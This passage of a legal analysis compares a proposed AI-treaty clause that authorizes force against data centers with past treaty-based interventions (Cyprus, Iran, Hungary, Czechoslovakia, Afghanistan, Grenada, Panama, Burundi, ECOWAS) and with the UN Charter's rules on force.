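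The 1960 treaty also let each guarantor decide for itself when consultation had failed, and Turkey landed troops five days after the coup. Article XII is looser, since a member can declare an emergency itself and skip the earlier steps. Its bans on taking territory and on permanent occupation would depend on the attacker's restraint, as the 1960 treaty's "sole aim" condition did. The risk that a member breaks these bans is greater if it sends troops to seize a data center than if it bombs one from the air, because troops can stay.

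Both AI drafts provide for an Executive Council to review a strike afterward. The Cyprus treaty had no such review, but a ruling made after a strike comes too late to prevent it. The 1960 negotiators created an independent tribunal for disputes about military bases, but not for disputes about the clause that Turkey later used to justify an invasion.

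## What Cold War claims of a treaty right to intervene show

Turkey justified its intervention in Cyprus mainly by citing a treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States also cited treaties when they sent troops into smaller countries during the Cold War, but they nearly always added another justification, usually an invitation or self-defense. Some of these treaties plainly allowed troops to enter, while others contained only general promises of cooperation that the intervening government interpreted too broadly.

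### Two early treaties with an explicit right

The United States occupied Cuba after the Spanish-American War of 1898 and agreed to leave only if it had a right to return. In a 1903 treaty, Cuba consented that the United States "may exercise the right to intervene" to preserve Cuban independence or to maintain a government able to protect life, property and individual liberty. American troops returned in 1906, after Cuba's president asked for them, and the United States governed the island until 1909. In 1912 it landed marines despite the protests of Cuba's president at the time, José Miguel Gómez, but told Cuba that this was not intervention. The two governments ended the right in a 1934 treaty.

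The 1903 treaty shows that states have written clauses as blunt as Article XII of the AI drafts. It is weak evidence on whether such clauses are valid now, because in 1903 international law did not yet generally forbid war.

Soviet Russia obtained a narrower right from Persia, now Iran, in a treaty of friendship signed in February 1921. Article 6, in the English text published by the League of Nations (1922), allowed Russia to send troops into Persia if a third party tried to use the country as a base against Russia and Persia could not stop it after being asked once. The troops had to leave when the danger had passed. Persia asked what the article covered, and the Russian representative in Tehran replied in December 1921 that it applied only to preparations for a considerable armed attack by supporters of the overthrown Russian regime or their foreign backers, according to the text in the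 CIA's *Annex to NSC Item on Iran* (1959).

Moscow invoked Article 6 to send troops into Iran in August 1941, two months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Soviet note cited the article and described the entry of troops as temporary and for self-defense. British troops entered Iran at the same time, although Britain had no such treaty. The Soviet complaint was about German agents, who were not obviously the attackers that the 1921 note described.

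In a note preserved in the British Library's *Persia* (1941), Iran's ambassador in Moscow protested against an "incorrect interpretation" of Article 6. He asked for the advance to stop and promised that Iran would expel the Germans, but he did not claim that the article was invalid. According to a second telegram from Steinhardt, the ambassador wrote the note on his own initiative, and the Soviet authorities failed to transmit the telegram he sent to tell Tehran about it. The note is therefore weak evidence of his government's legal position.

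### Iran's argument after 1945

Once both countries had joined the UN, Iran could argue that Article 6 no longer allowed Soviet troops to enter. Lawyers at Iran's embassy in Washington drafted an opinion for the Shah in July 1948, and the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Iran* summarizes it. The lawyers accepted that Article 6 was part of a valid treaty, but held that both countries' obligations under the UN Charter prevailed over it. They concluded that Soviet troops would need Iran's "free and present consent". Without it, they said, a Soviet government that believed the article's conditions were met should take the matter to the Security Council.

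The lawyers added that if Soviet troops came anyway, Iran could resist by force whether or not the conditions in Article 6 were met. The State Department told its embassy that it "concurs fully". This position is almost the reverse of the no-retaliation promise in Article XII of the AI drafts.

The 1948 opinion is unusually close to test case 1 because it assumes a valid treaty, an explicit right to send troops and a party that now objects. But Iran was the likely target and the United States was the Soviet Union's main rival, so neither was impartial. Iran was also slow to argue publicly that the UN Charter prevailed over the 1921 treaty. Its ambassador, Hussein Ala, told the American secretary of state in 1949 that he had spent more than a year urging his government to notify the UN of that position. According to the US State Department's *Current Situation in Iran vis-à-vis the Soviet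 Union* (1949), Iran feared provoking Moscow and doubted that a protest would work.

The Soviet Union continued to use the treaty to pressure Iran. Its foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, complained that Iran's acceptance of American military aid was incompatible with the treaty, *Time* reported. But the Soviet Union never again sent troops into Iran under Article 6. Iran announced on 6 November 1979 that it was abrogating the 1921 treaty along with a 1959 agreement with the United States, according to the British FCO's *Telegram Number 1092* (1979).

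*Termination of the USSR's Treaty Right of Intervention in Iran*, a journal comment published soon afterward (1980), points out that Charter obligations prevail under Article 103 because they rank higher than other treaty obligations, not just because the Charter is newer. They therefore also override conflicting agreements made after 1945, so a drafter could not avoid Iran's argument by noting that the AI treaty is newer than the Charter.

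### Hungary and Czechoslovakia under the Warsaw Pact

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe, gave no member a right to send troops into another against its will. In the pact's founding treaty, the *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance* (1955), the parties renounce force in Article 1 and promise in Article 8 not to interfere in one another's domestic affairs. Article 4 provides for joint defense against an armed attack in Europe. The wording most useful to Moscow was in Article 5, which calls for "other concerted action" needed to strengthen the members' defenses and protect them against possible aggression.

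Soviet troops moved into Budapest on 24 October 1956, after a mass demonstration against the government turned violent. The Soviet government said the Hungarian government had requested them, though it remains unclear who made the request and whether they had the authority to make it. On 30 October the Soviet government declared that a Warsaw Pact member could station troops in another only with the host's consent. The new prime minister, Imre Nagy, wanted the troops out. When more arrived, he protested that Hungary had not agreed to them and that their entry violated the Warsaw Pact. On 1 November he announced that Hungary was leaving the pact.

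The Soviet army attacked Budapest on 4 November 1956. János Kádár announced a rival government that day and asked for Soviet help. Moscow and Kádár defended the intervention as a response to a government's request. They also cited Article 5 of the Warsaw Pact and said they were applying a treaty that concerned only its members. Their position depended on treating Kádár as the government, although he could not have held power without Soviet troops.

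The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council draft resolution, so the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, according to the United Nations University's *2nd emergency special session* (2024). The Assembly condemned the use of Soviet forces in Hungary and called for their withdrawal. In the same resolution, it also reminded Moscow of the Soviet declaration of 30 October on non-intervention. The Assembly's voting record, *The situation in Hungary* (1956), shows that only the Soviet Union and its allies voted against the resolution. India, Egypt and Yugoslavia were among those that abstained.

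In 1968 Moscow took more care to get an invitation before invading. Alexander Dubček, the Czechoslovak party leader, had relaxed censorship and begun political reforms. Five hardliners in the party leadership wrote secretly to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who later used the letter from Indra, Kolder and colleagues (1968) as a formal justification for the invasion. In the translation in Virginia Tech's *Module 05*, they say they will fight with their own means first, and that Brezhnev should treat the letter as a plea for intervention if those fail. They also ask him to keep the letter secret, which made it hard to use as public proof of consent.

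Troops from the Soviet Union and four allies invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. The next day the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, told the Security Council that the Czechoslovak government had asked for them, and that the allies had acted under their mutual treaty obligations and the UN Charter. He also invoked self-defense. In the UN Security Council's record, *Fourteen Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1968), George Ball, replying for the United States, pointed out that the invaders could not agree on who had invited them. An official Soviet statement referred to unnamed party and state officials, while Poland referred to "activists" and East Germany to "personalities".

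Czechoslovakia's National Assembly and foreign minister objected at once. The Assembly met under occupation and unanimously declared that the invasion violated international law and the Warsaw Treaty. Radio Prague's *Words, words, words… The United Nations and the 1968 invasion* recounts that the foreign minister, Jiří Hájek, who had been abroad, traveled to New York to deny that anyone had requested the intervention. Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to condemn the invasion, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution.

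The letter did not become public until the 1990s. The Czech Security Services Archive's *Two Letters from Czechoslovakia* describes it and a second letter, signed by only one of the five officials. Vasil Bilak, the last living signatory, was by then facing charges of crimes against peace. Even if Moscow had presented the letter in 1968, five party officials acting without the government's knowledge could not have given the state's consent.

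### Shared purpose as a ground for force

The most ambitious Soviet justification appeared in the party newspaper *Pravda* a month after the invasion. Kovalev (1968), in *The International Obligations of Socialist Countries*, argued that each communist party could choose its own path as long as it did not harm socialism at home, the other socialist countries or the workers' movement. He claimed that weakening any link in the socialist system affected every socialist country, so the others had a duty to act. He answered the objection that the invasion was illegal by arguing that legal norms were subordinate to the laws of class struggle. His argument became known as the Brezhnev doctrine.

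The AI drafts rest on a similar argument. Their members declare that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them, and so treat an attack on a member that departs from the common purpose as defensive. Kovalev also presented force as a last resort after political measures had failed, as Article XII does. Both his argument and the drafts make it hard to leave. Kovalev treated Czechoslovak neutrality as an injury to the whole bloc, and Article XV keeps former members subject to attack if they pursue superintelligence.

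The AI drafts name military action openly and set numerical training limits that apply even to the strongest members, whereas the Warsaw Treaty promised non-interference and Moscow announced its doctrine only after the invasion. The danger the AI drafts address could also kill people in other countries, which Dubček's reforms could not, so an AI treaty's members would have a better policy reason to act. But a shared purpose does not supply the consent of a member that objects, and it lets the stronger states decide who has betrayed that purpose. This is a particular risk where Article XII depends on what a data center is "aimed at" rather than on a measured training run.

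The Soviet Union abandoned the doctrine in 1989. That December, the five states that had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 jointly condemned the invasion as interference in the country's internal affairs.

### Afghanistan and Grenada: treaties that required agreement

The Soviet Union and Afghanistan signed a treaty of friendship in December 1978. Article 4 says that the two countries will consult and take appropriate measures, by agreement, to protect their security, independence and territorial integrity. Under this wording, a Soviet deployment needed Afghan agreement, so the treaty added little to an ordinary invitation.

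Afghanistan's communist leaders had repeatedly asked for Soviet troops during 1979. But when the troops arrived in force that December, they killed the country's leader, Hafizullah Amin, and installed Babrak Karmal. Moscow justified the intervention by citing Afghan requests, the 1978 treaty and the right of self-defense in Article 51. Amin's earlier requests could hardly have been consent to his own overthrow, and Karmal took power only after the operation had begun.

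In January 1980, the Security Council voted 13 to 2 for the withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. In Resolution ES-6/2, the General Assembly then deplored the "armed intervention" and called for immediate withdrawal, without naming the Soviet Union or discussing the treaty.

The United States made a comparable argument about Grenada, a Caribbean island of about 100,000 people. In October 1983 a faction of the ruling party killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, and the army took over. American troops invaded on 25 October with small contingents from neighboring states. The United States cited a decision by the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), just as it had cited a regional body's decision for its 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba. Grenada belonged to the OECS, but the United States did not.

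Article 8 of the OECS's 1981 treaty covers collective defense against external aggression, including by mercenaries, under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It does not mention restoring order after a coup. Under Article 6, decisions need the unanimous vote of the members present and have no effect until absent members ratify them. Grenada was absent, and its military rulers opposed the invasion. The organization's decision was therefore a poor basis for force against Grenada, even if its other members agreed.

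The United States also cited a written request from the governor-general, Paul Scoon, who represented the British monarch, Grenada's head of state. The letter was dated 24 October, but critics doubted that Scoon had signed it before the landing, and lawyers disagreed about whether a largely ceremonial official could invite an army. But because the cabinet was dead or deposed, he had a better claim to speak for the state than Kádár or Karmal had.

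In February 1984 the State Department's legal adviser, Davis Robinson, gave three legal grounds for the invasion of Grenada: the governor-general's request, the regional organization's decision and the protection of American citizens. He expressly did not rely on self-defense. The General Assembly had already called the invasion a flagrant violation of international law in Resolution 38/7, after the United States vetoed a similar text in the Security Council.

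### Panama: an explicit right from after the Charter

The Cold War text closest to Article XII is a condition the US Senate added to a treaty with Panama. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand the Panama Canal to Panama by the end of 1999, and the two countries signed a separate, permanent treaty on the canal's neutrality. Before approving the neutrality treaty in March 1978, the Senate added a condition proposed by Senator Dennis DeConcini. Under this condition, if the canal closes or anyone interferes with its operation, each country may independently take the steps it considers necessary to reopen it, "including the use of military force in the Republic of Panama".

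The condition lets one party judge the need and act alone, as Article XII does. It probably meets Hafner's standard for consent given by treaty. But the neutrality treaty also includes a statement, agreed by the two presidents, that denies any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs and says American action will never be directed against Panama's territorial integrity or political independence. The Senate added a similar assurance in April after Panamanians objected to DeConcini's wording.

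Panama responded in its own ratification, accepting the neutrality treaty on the understanding that both countries remained bound by the Charter, including Article 2(4), and by the non-intervention rules of the Organization of American States. It also declared that it would reject any attempt to intervene in its affairs. The United States exchanged ratifications on those terms. Each government could thus interpret the treaty to suit its own position, much as Greece and Turkey had done with the word "action" in 1959.

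The United States invaded Panama on 20 December 1989 to remove its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking. President George H.W. Bush said one of his aims was to protect the canal treaties. But his government's main legal argument was self-defense, based on attacks on American personnel, including the killing of a US marine. The government also said that Guillermo Endara, who had apparently won an election that Noriega annulled, welcomed the operation. Endara took the oath of office on an American base shortly before the troops moved.

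The DeConcini condition would have been hard to invoke because ships were passing through the canal normally until the invasion briefly closed it. In Resolution 44/240, the General Assembly called the intervention a flagrant violation of international law and demanded respect for the canal treaties. The Assembly therefore regarded the treaties as valid while rejecting the invasion, as Cyprus has done with the Treaty of Guarantee.

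The neutrality treaty is still in force, and the United States has begun citing it again. In January 2025 President Donald Trump declined to rule out force to regain the canal. Panama wrote to the UN secretary-general, citing the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. The following month the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Panama's president that Chinese influence around the canal violated the neutrality treaty, and that without immediate changes the United States would take measures to protect its treaty rights. The immediate concern was that a Hong Kong company operated ports at both ends of the canal. Running a port does not obviously interfere with the canal's operation, and Panama denied that China had any control over the canal. American troops did return for training under an April 2025 memorandum, but with Panama's agreement.

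### What the added grounds suggest

In the five interventions after 1945, the intervening state never relied on the treaty alone:

| Intervention | Grounds claimed besides the treaty | UN vote (for, against, abstaining) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, 1956 | Requests from Hungarian officials and from Kádár | Assembly: 50–8–15 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | A supposed government request; self-defense | Security Council: 10–2–3, vetoed |
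| Afghanistan, 1979 | Afghan requests; self-defense | Assembly: 104–18–18 |
| Grenada, 1983 | The governor-general's request; protection of nationals | Assembly: 108–9–27 |
| Panama, 1989 | Self-defense; Endara's approval | Assembly: 75–20–40 |

In every case the intervening government claimed that someone in the target country had approved. The Soviet Union kept a secret letter in 1968, and the United States waited for Endara's oath in 1989. This suggests that both valued consent given at the time even though they had treaties, since they would have had less reason to take these steps if they thought their treaty rights were enough.

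This evidence has limits. Lawyers routinely offer several arguments in case one fails, so adding a second does not prove they thought the first was bad. More importantly, four of the five interventions relied on treaties that did not authorize force against an unwilling member. Moscow needed an invitation in Prague because the Warsaw Treaty gave it no stronger legal basis. Panama was the only case in which the intervening state had a modern clause that expressly allowed force, and the facts did not fit that clause.

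### Whether the votes rejected the principle

A defender of Article XII could accept all five condemnations and still argue that they don't settle whether states can consent to force by treaty. On this reading, states objected to the facts of each case. Ball's main reply in 1968 was that the invitation was a fraud, and Hájek's was that it did not exist. Neither needed to argue that force would have been unlawful even under a genuine treaty right. Kádár and Karmal owed their positions to foreign troops, the OECS had not followed its own treaty, and nobody had closed the Panama Canal. An AI treaty with a clear clause and a proven violation would present a case the Assembly has never voted on.

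The size of the votes does not refute this argument, because states often vote with their allies. 33 more states voted to condemn the intervention in Grenada than the one in Panama, although the treaty argument was about equally strong in both cases. The resolutions also did not explain how a treaty right would fit with Article 2(4).

But the counter-reading works less well for Iran. The 1948 opinion assumed that the treaty was valid and that its conditions might be met, yet it still required consent at the time of the intervention. Owen's 1979 State Department memo on the Soviet–Afghan treaty was even stricter. Both documents address the principle, although the American position was not consistent, since between 1948 and 1979 the Senate had insisted on a right to use force in Panama.

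The Cold War record therefore supports, but does not prove, the view that consent lapses when a government objects. It also points to a danger in test case 1, where a member that wanted to bomb a data center over the host government's objection would probably look for a minister, general or opposition leader willing to request the strike. That request would be no more valid as consent than the letter to Brezhnev unless the person could lawfully speak for the state at the time of the strike.

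## What the African Union's right to intervene shows

The Cold War treaties mostly served one powerful state that wanted to send troops into a weaker one. The founding treaty of the African Union (AU), an organization of 55 states, gives the right to intervene to the organization itself, in which the target state has a vote. Few modern treaties come closer to establishing states' consent to force in advance.

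### Intervention with and without a request

Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of July 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state "pursuant to a decision of the Assembly" in grave circumstances, namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, made up of the heads of state and government of all the members, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority.

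Individual member states have no right to intervene under Article 4(h). Milestone Documents' *Constitutive Act of the African Union* notes that Article 4 also forbids them to use force against one another or interfere in one another's internal affairs. A state that sent its army across a border to stop a genocide could not rely on Article 4(h) unless the Assembly had decided to intervene.

Article 4(j) covers the easier case, in which a member asks the Union to intervene to restore peace and security. The request is ordinary consent, given at the time. Article 4(h) would add almost nothing if it also depended on a request, so a court would find it hard to read a requirement of fresh consent into Article 4(h).

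In July 2003 AU members adopted a protocol that would add a fourth ground for intervention, a "serious threat to legitimate order". This could cover a coup or an uprising, which would let the Union intervene to protect a government as well as a population. The protocol needs 36 ratifications and had 28 by 2014, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. The AU's treaty list, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, showed no date of entry into force in mid-2026, so only the three original grounds apply.

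### Burundi refuses a force

The AU has come close to using Article 4(h) once, in Burundi. Violence began in April 2015 over President Pierre Nkurunziza's bid for a third term. On 11 December, gunmen attacked three military posts in the capital, Bujumbura, and security forces reportedly rounded up and executed suspects afterward. Even the government counted at least 87 dead. Dersso (2016), a legal scholar whose account of the AU's decision draws on notes from the summit debates, calls this the deadliest incident since Burundi's civil war ended in 2005.

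Six days later the AU's Peace and Security Council, a fifteen-member body that handles crises, authorized a mission known by its French acronym, MAPROBU. The Council's *Communiqué* (2015) provides for up to 5,000 soldiers and police for an initial six months, with a mandate that includes protecting civilians. The Council urged Burundi to accept the mission within 96 hours and noted that members had agreed by treaty to accept and implement its decisions. If Burundi refused, the Council would recommend that the Assembly intervene under Article 4(h).

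Dersso describes this as the first time the AU expressly relied on Article 4(h). The decision's wording is more cautious, since the Council planned to use the article only if Burundi refused consent. As Dersso explains, only the Assembly, not the Council, can authorize sending troops without the host government's consent.

AU officials softened the threat almost at once. On 19 December, before the 96-hour deadline expired, the head of the AU Commission, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, wrote to the UN secretary-general that planning for the mission assumed Burundi would consent. Ban (2015) forwarded her letter to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*. The Security Council had already urged Burundians to cooperate with the proposed mission, according to *UN Security Council calls for stepped up mediation efforts in conflict-torn Burundi* (2015). But the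 Council never adopted the supporting Chapter VII resolution the AU had requested.

Burundi's parliament unanimously rejected the force. DW's *Burundian lawmakers oppose African peacekeepers* (2015) reports that some members dismissed talk of a looming genocide as baseless rumor during the debate. The foreign minister called MAPROBU an invasion force. DW's *Burundi president vows to fight AU peacekeepers* (2015) reports that Nkurunziza said on state radio on 30 December that the troops' arrival would be an attack on Burundi and that every Burundian must fight them.

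Burundi set out its legal position in a memorandum for the AU summit, which its UN ambassador later sent to the Security Council (Shingiro (2016), in *Letter dated 4 February 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Burundi*). The government denied that anyone had committed genocide or crimes against humanity in Burundi. It also asserted that nobody could deploy a force without the member state's consent. The denial concerns whether the facts satisfied Article 4(h), but the assertion about consent, if correct, would leave Article 4(h) with no effect.

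### The AU backs down

The AU dropped the plan before the Assembly met. On 29 January 2016 the Peace and Security Council met again, this time as a summit of heads of state, although most of them sent ministers or ambassadors. Burundi was a member of the Council but had to leave after making its statement.

According to Dersso, Tanzania's foreign minister argued that the violence had eased, that talks could still succeed and that troops would cause panic. Equatorial Guinea's president said it was too early to send them but that the AU could return to the idea if dialogue failed. In Dersso's account, only Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, objected on principle. He said there was nothing to discuss without the consent of the government the people had elected, and promised to fight a forced deployment "tooth and nail".

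Accounts differ on whether anyone defended the plan. ISS Today's *Are African heads of state dropping the ball in Burundi?* (2016) reports that Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, spoke in favor of sending troops, while Dersso writes that no member state championed the force. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2016) notes Burundi's rejection and records that the Council decided not to deploy MAPROBU because it considered deployment premature.

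The Assembly met over the next two days, with Burundi taking part, and did not vote on intervention. Its decision on Burundi, in the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolution* (2016), was to send a delegation of heads of state to consult on dialogue and stabilization. The decision mentions neither MAPROBU nor Article 4(h). Chad's president, Idriss Déby, who was chairing, told Burundi that it was sovereign but could not claim that everything was fine. He also said the AU could not force it to accept the troops.

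### What Burundi's refusal proves about advance consent

The Burundi case gives only indirect support to the view that treaty consent lapses when a government objects. Tanzania and Equatorial Guinea argued that the situation was not grave enough and that diplomacy had not been exhausted. Both arguments are compatible with a valid right to intervene over a government's objection. Nobody with authority to speak for the AU ruled that Burundi's refusal had cancelled its advance consent, and Déby's remark could as easily have been about politics as about law.

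The AU's conduct is more telling. Burundi had accepted Article 4(h) and promised to carry out the Peace and Security Council's decisions, yet AU officials spent six weeks asking it to consent again. *ISS Today* attributes the AU's retreat to African states' unwillingness to set a precedent for intervening against a government's will. DW also reported that the AU lacked support for the two-thirds Assembly vote it would have needed. The commentary *In hindsight* concludes that AU leaders are not ready to intervene in a member state without its consent.

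Every member of the Assembly has a reason for restraint, because voting to override another government's objection makes it easier for others to override its own. But under Article XII of the AI drafts, a powerful member could act alone and might not expect anyone to use the clause against it.

Even so, Dersso thinks the threat helped to restart peace talks in late December and to reduce the violence, while conceding that the effect on violence is hard to measure. This modestly supports Scher and colleagues' belief that a force clause can deter. But a threat that members then abandon is also harmful, and *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016) found that the dispute had seriously damaged the AU's credibility.

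### West African interventions

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has been much more willing to use force than the African Union. Its 1999 protocol on conflict and security lets a council of member states authorize military intervention on several grounds, including the overthrow of an elected government. The protocol does not require the country concerned to request intervention, but someone with a claim to lead that country has asked for help before each of the main operations.

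In Liberia, President Samuel Doe asked ECOWAS for a peacekeeping force in July 1990, when rebels had him trapped in the capital. Troops landed in August over the objections of Charles Taylor, whose rebels held most of the country. In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in May 1997. Kabbah went into exile and appealed for help, and a Nigerian-led force drove out the junta in February 1998. The UN Security Council had authorized neither operation in advance, though it had let ECOWAS enforce an embargo on Sierra Leone. It later commended ECOWAS's efforts in Liberia and welcomed the end of the junta.

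ECOWAS intervened in The Gambia a year after Jammeh's speech on Burundi, when he had lost the December 2016 election and refused to leave. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017 and asked for international help. ECOWAS troops crossed the border that day, and Jammeh went into exile two days later. The Security Council had backed ECOWAS's efforts to secure the election result, "by political means first", but several of its members said that this did not authorize force. Jammeh had insisted in 2016 on the consent of an elected government, and by that standard Barrow was entitled to give it.

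ECOWAS threatened force against Niger after soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. It gave them a week to restore him and then ordered its standby force to prepare. Niger had agreed to the 1999 protocol, and Bazoum publicly asked for foreign help to restore constitutional order, though he did not expressly ask for an invasion. The junta objected, and Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. The AU merely took note of the planned deployment. ECOWAS never invaded, and all three countries left the organization in January 2025.

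Benin was the simplest case. When soldiers announced a coup on 7 December 2025, President Patrice Talon's government was still functioning and asked Nigeria for air support and troops. Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers that day, ECOWAS ordered in part of its standby force, and Talon stayed in power.

Barrow and Kabbah did not control their countries when they asked for help, so West African practice supports a broad view of who may consent. It does not support using force against a recognized government that objects, because ECOWAS never did that in these cases. In test case 1, the objecting government is recognized and in control.

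### Whether the AU needs the Security Council

Article 53 of the UN Charter requires regional organizations to get the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action, but Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act does not mention the Council. *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (Tladi, 2022) describes the central question in the debate as whether Article 4(h) creates a new exception to the ban on force.

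The AU addressed the issue in March 2005 in *The Common African Position on the Proposed Reform of the United Nations*, known as the Ezulwini Consensus. Two of its passages point in different directions. In one, the AU agrees that regional organizations should intervene with the Security Council's approval, but adds that in urgent situations the Council could give it "after the fact". In the other, the AU lists Article 4(h) alongside self-defense under Article 51 as a permissible basis for force. The AU thus accepted a role for the Council without accepting that it must always approve an intervention beforehand.

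In a survey of the scholarship, Svicevic reads the AU's treaties as allowing force without the Security Council's authorization, but notes that the AU had not used this power in twenty years. Tladi quotes Tiyanjana Maluwa's description of Article 4(h) as African states' most consequential recent contribution to international law. Tladi also reports that Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis doubt that the article means what many of its supporters think. Mpunga Biayi and Badinga Citala, in *La compatibilité de l'article 4(h) de l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, argue from the article's wording, purpose and history that its founders did not intend to challenge the UN system. Amvane takes a middle position, arguing that the AU may intervene while the Council has made no decision but not after it has expressly refused.

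The AU's later conduct supports the scholars who think it needs Security Council authorization, or at least does not support their opponents. The preamble to the African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* acknowledges the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. De Wet, in *Evolving Role of ECOWAS and the SADC in Peace Operations*, found that every AU peace operation until then had complied with the UN Charter. Even in the Burundi crisis, the AU asked for a Chapter VII resolution. It may have wanted UN money and political support more than permission, but a state arguing that Article 4(h) has displaced the Charter still cannot cite a completed intervention.

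### How the AI drafts compare

Article XII of the AI drafts is broader than Article 4(h) in most respects:

| | African Union, Article 4(h) | AI drafts, Article XII |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The Assembly, by consensus or two-thirds | Any single member |
| Trigger | War crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity | Credible evidence of forbidden AI development, or of an imminent intention to pursue it |
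| Who is exposed | Members only | Members, former members and states that never joined |
| When the collective decision comes | Before any force | After the strike, as a review |

The AU's main protection against abuse is that it must decide collectively before it intervenes, but this process is slow. In the Burundi case, 43 days passed between the decision to send troops and the decision not to, while the data center in the test cases is two weeks from the training limit. An AI treaty that copied the AU's procedure would need a body that could meet within hours and whose members were willing to vote for force against one of their own.

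The AI drafts' trigger is easier to apply in one respect, because inspectors can measure a training run against a numerical limit, whereas governments disagreed about whether the killings in Burundi were grave enough for Article 4(h). But the three crimes in Article 4(h) are narrow categories that courts have applied for decades, and each involves atrocities, while a company could exceed the drafts' training limit without hurting anyone.

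The AU never claimed that Article 4(h) applied to non-member states. Morocco did not join the AU until January 2017, and before then the Assembly had no right under the article to intervene there. A member state can leave the AU on one year's notice, after which the Constitutive Act no longer binds it.

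## Checking the clause against the UN Charter and the Security Council's powers

The African Union has never sent troops over a government's objection, so it has been able to leave open whether it needs the UN Security Council's approval. An AI treaty that authorized such force would have to address that question, because nearly every state that might join is one of the UN's 193 members, and a new treaty does not release members from their duties under the Charter.

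### Article 103 and conflicting treaties

Article 103 puts a UN member's Charter obligations above its other treaty obligations. To apply it, a lawyer would first identify the Charter obligation, which can come from the Charter's text or from a binding decision of the Security Council. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a set of non-binding conclusions on clashes between legal rules, confirms that Article 103 covers both. According to *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter*, a law journal article on the war in Ukraine and other cases, courts and scholars have discussed Article 103 only for Council decisions. A force clause raises the less familiar problem of a treaty that clashes with the Charter's text.

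Whether Article XII of the AI drafts conflicts with the Charter depends on how conflict is defined. On a narrow definition, two rules conflict only if a state cannot obey both. Article XII says that a member "may" take Protective Actions, so a member can obey both the treaty and the Charter by not using force. Article 103 of the Charter also mentions only "obligations", so a supporter of the treaty can argue that a permission never conflicts with the Charter. The International Law Commission uses a wider definition, under which two rules conflict if both are valid and applicable but point to incompatible decisions, so that someone has to choose between them. On that definition, Article XII and the Charter conflict, because a court judging a strike would have to make that choice.

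The narrow definition of conflict would not help the attacker. If the treaty's permission to use force does not conflict with the Charter, Article 103 does not apply, but the ban on force in Article 2(4) still does.

Article XII also imposes some duties. Under paragraph 8, members promise not to impose sanctions on a state for a strike that meets the article's conditions. If a member carried out such a strike on a data center and the Security Council ordered every state to freeze the attacker's assets, the other members could not both keep their promise and obey the Council. The two obligations would conflict under any definition of conflict, and the Council's order would prevail.

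Conflicting with the Charter has milder effects than conflicting with a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission concludes that a rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, while a rule that conflicts with Article 103 becomes inapplicable, and only to the extent of the conflict. In the example, the promise not to impose sanctions would apply again once the Council lifted its order, and the inspections and the limits on training would apply throughout. Governments that wanted to save those limits would therefore prefer a court to rely on Article 103, but a court could do so only after finding that the clause was not void.

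A group of states also cannot agree among themselves to modify the ban on force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves, but not if the change would affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Restraining the use of force is one of the Charter's main purposes.

### Why another treaty cannot copy the Council's power

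The Charter is itself a treaty, so a supporter of the AI drafts might ask why a hundred states could not create a second body with the Security Council's power to authorize force. One common explanation is that states consented to this power when they joined the UN. If this is right, an AI treaty could perhaps obtain consent in the same way.

Johnston rejects that explanation, citing the Korean War. In June 1950 the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel North Korea's invasion. North Korea was not a UN member and had not consented to the Council's powers, yet nobody in the debates argued that the Council lacked power over a non-member. The Soviet Union, which was boycotting the Council, objected only that the Council had acted in its absence and that the wrong government held China's seat. Johnston concludes that customary international law itself exempts force authorized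 by the Council from the ban.

Korea is a single case, and some scholars explain it as collective self-defense or outside help in a civil war. But later practice also fits Johnston's account. Iraq in 1991 and Libya in 2011 resisted operations the Council had authorized, and their resistance did not make the force unlawful. By contrast, a state can withdraw an ordinary invitation to use force on its territory. Johnston cites James Crawford's remark to the International Law Commission that a state cannot give up this right.

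If Johnston is right, the members of an AI treaty could not give its Executive Council the same power by their consent alone. States in general would have to recognize that power, and Johnston finds no body outside the UN for which they have done so.

### Article 53 and regional organizations

Chapter VIII of the Charter allows states to form "regional arrangements or agencies" to help keep the peace. Under Article 53, the Security Council may use them for enforcement action, but they may not take such action without the Council's authorization. The only exception, for measures against the enemy states of the Second World War, is obsolete.

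The Charter does not define a regional arrangement. At the San Francisco conference Egypt proposed a definition based on geographical closeness and shared interests or culture, but the conference did not adopt it. This leaves some room for unusual groupings, but a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every country has no obvious region. Article 52 also limits regional arrangements to matters "appropriate for regional action", and a technology that the drafts treat as a threat to everyone hardly fits that description.

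An AI coalition would gain little from qualifying as a regional arrangement. Article 53 would require it to get the Security Council's authorization before using force. If it didn't qualify, Article 2(4)'s ban on force would apply to its members directly, and they would still need that authorization. Johnston thinks Article 53 merely reaffirms the ban for states that act through regional bodies.

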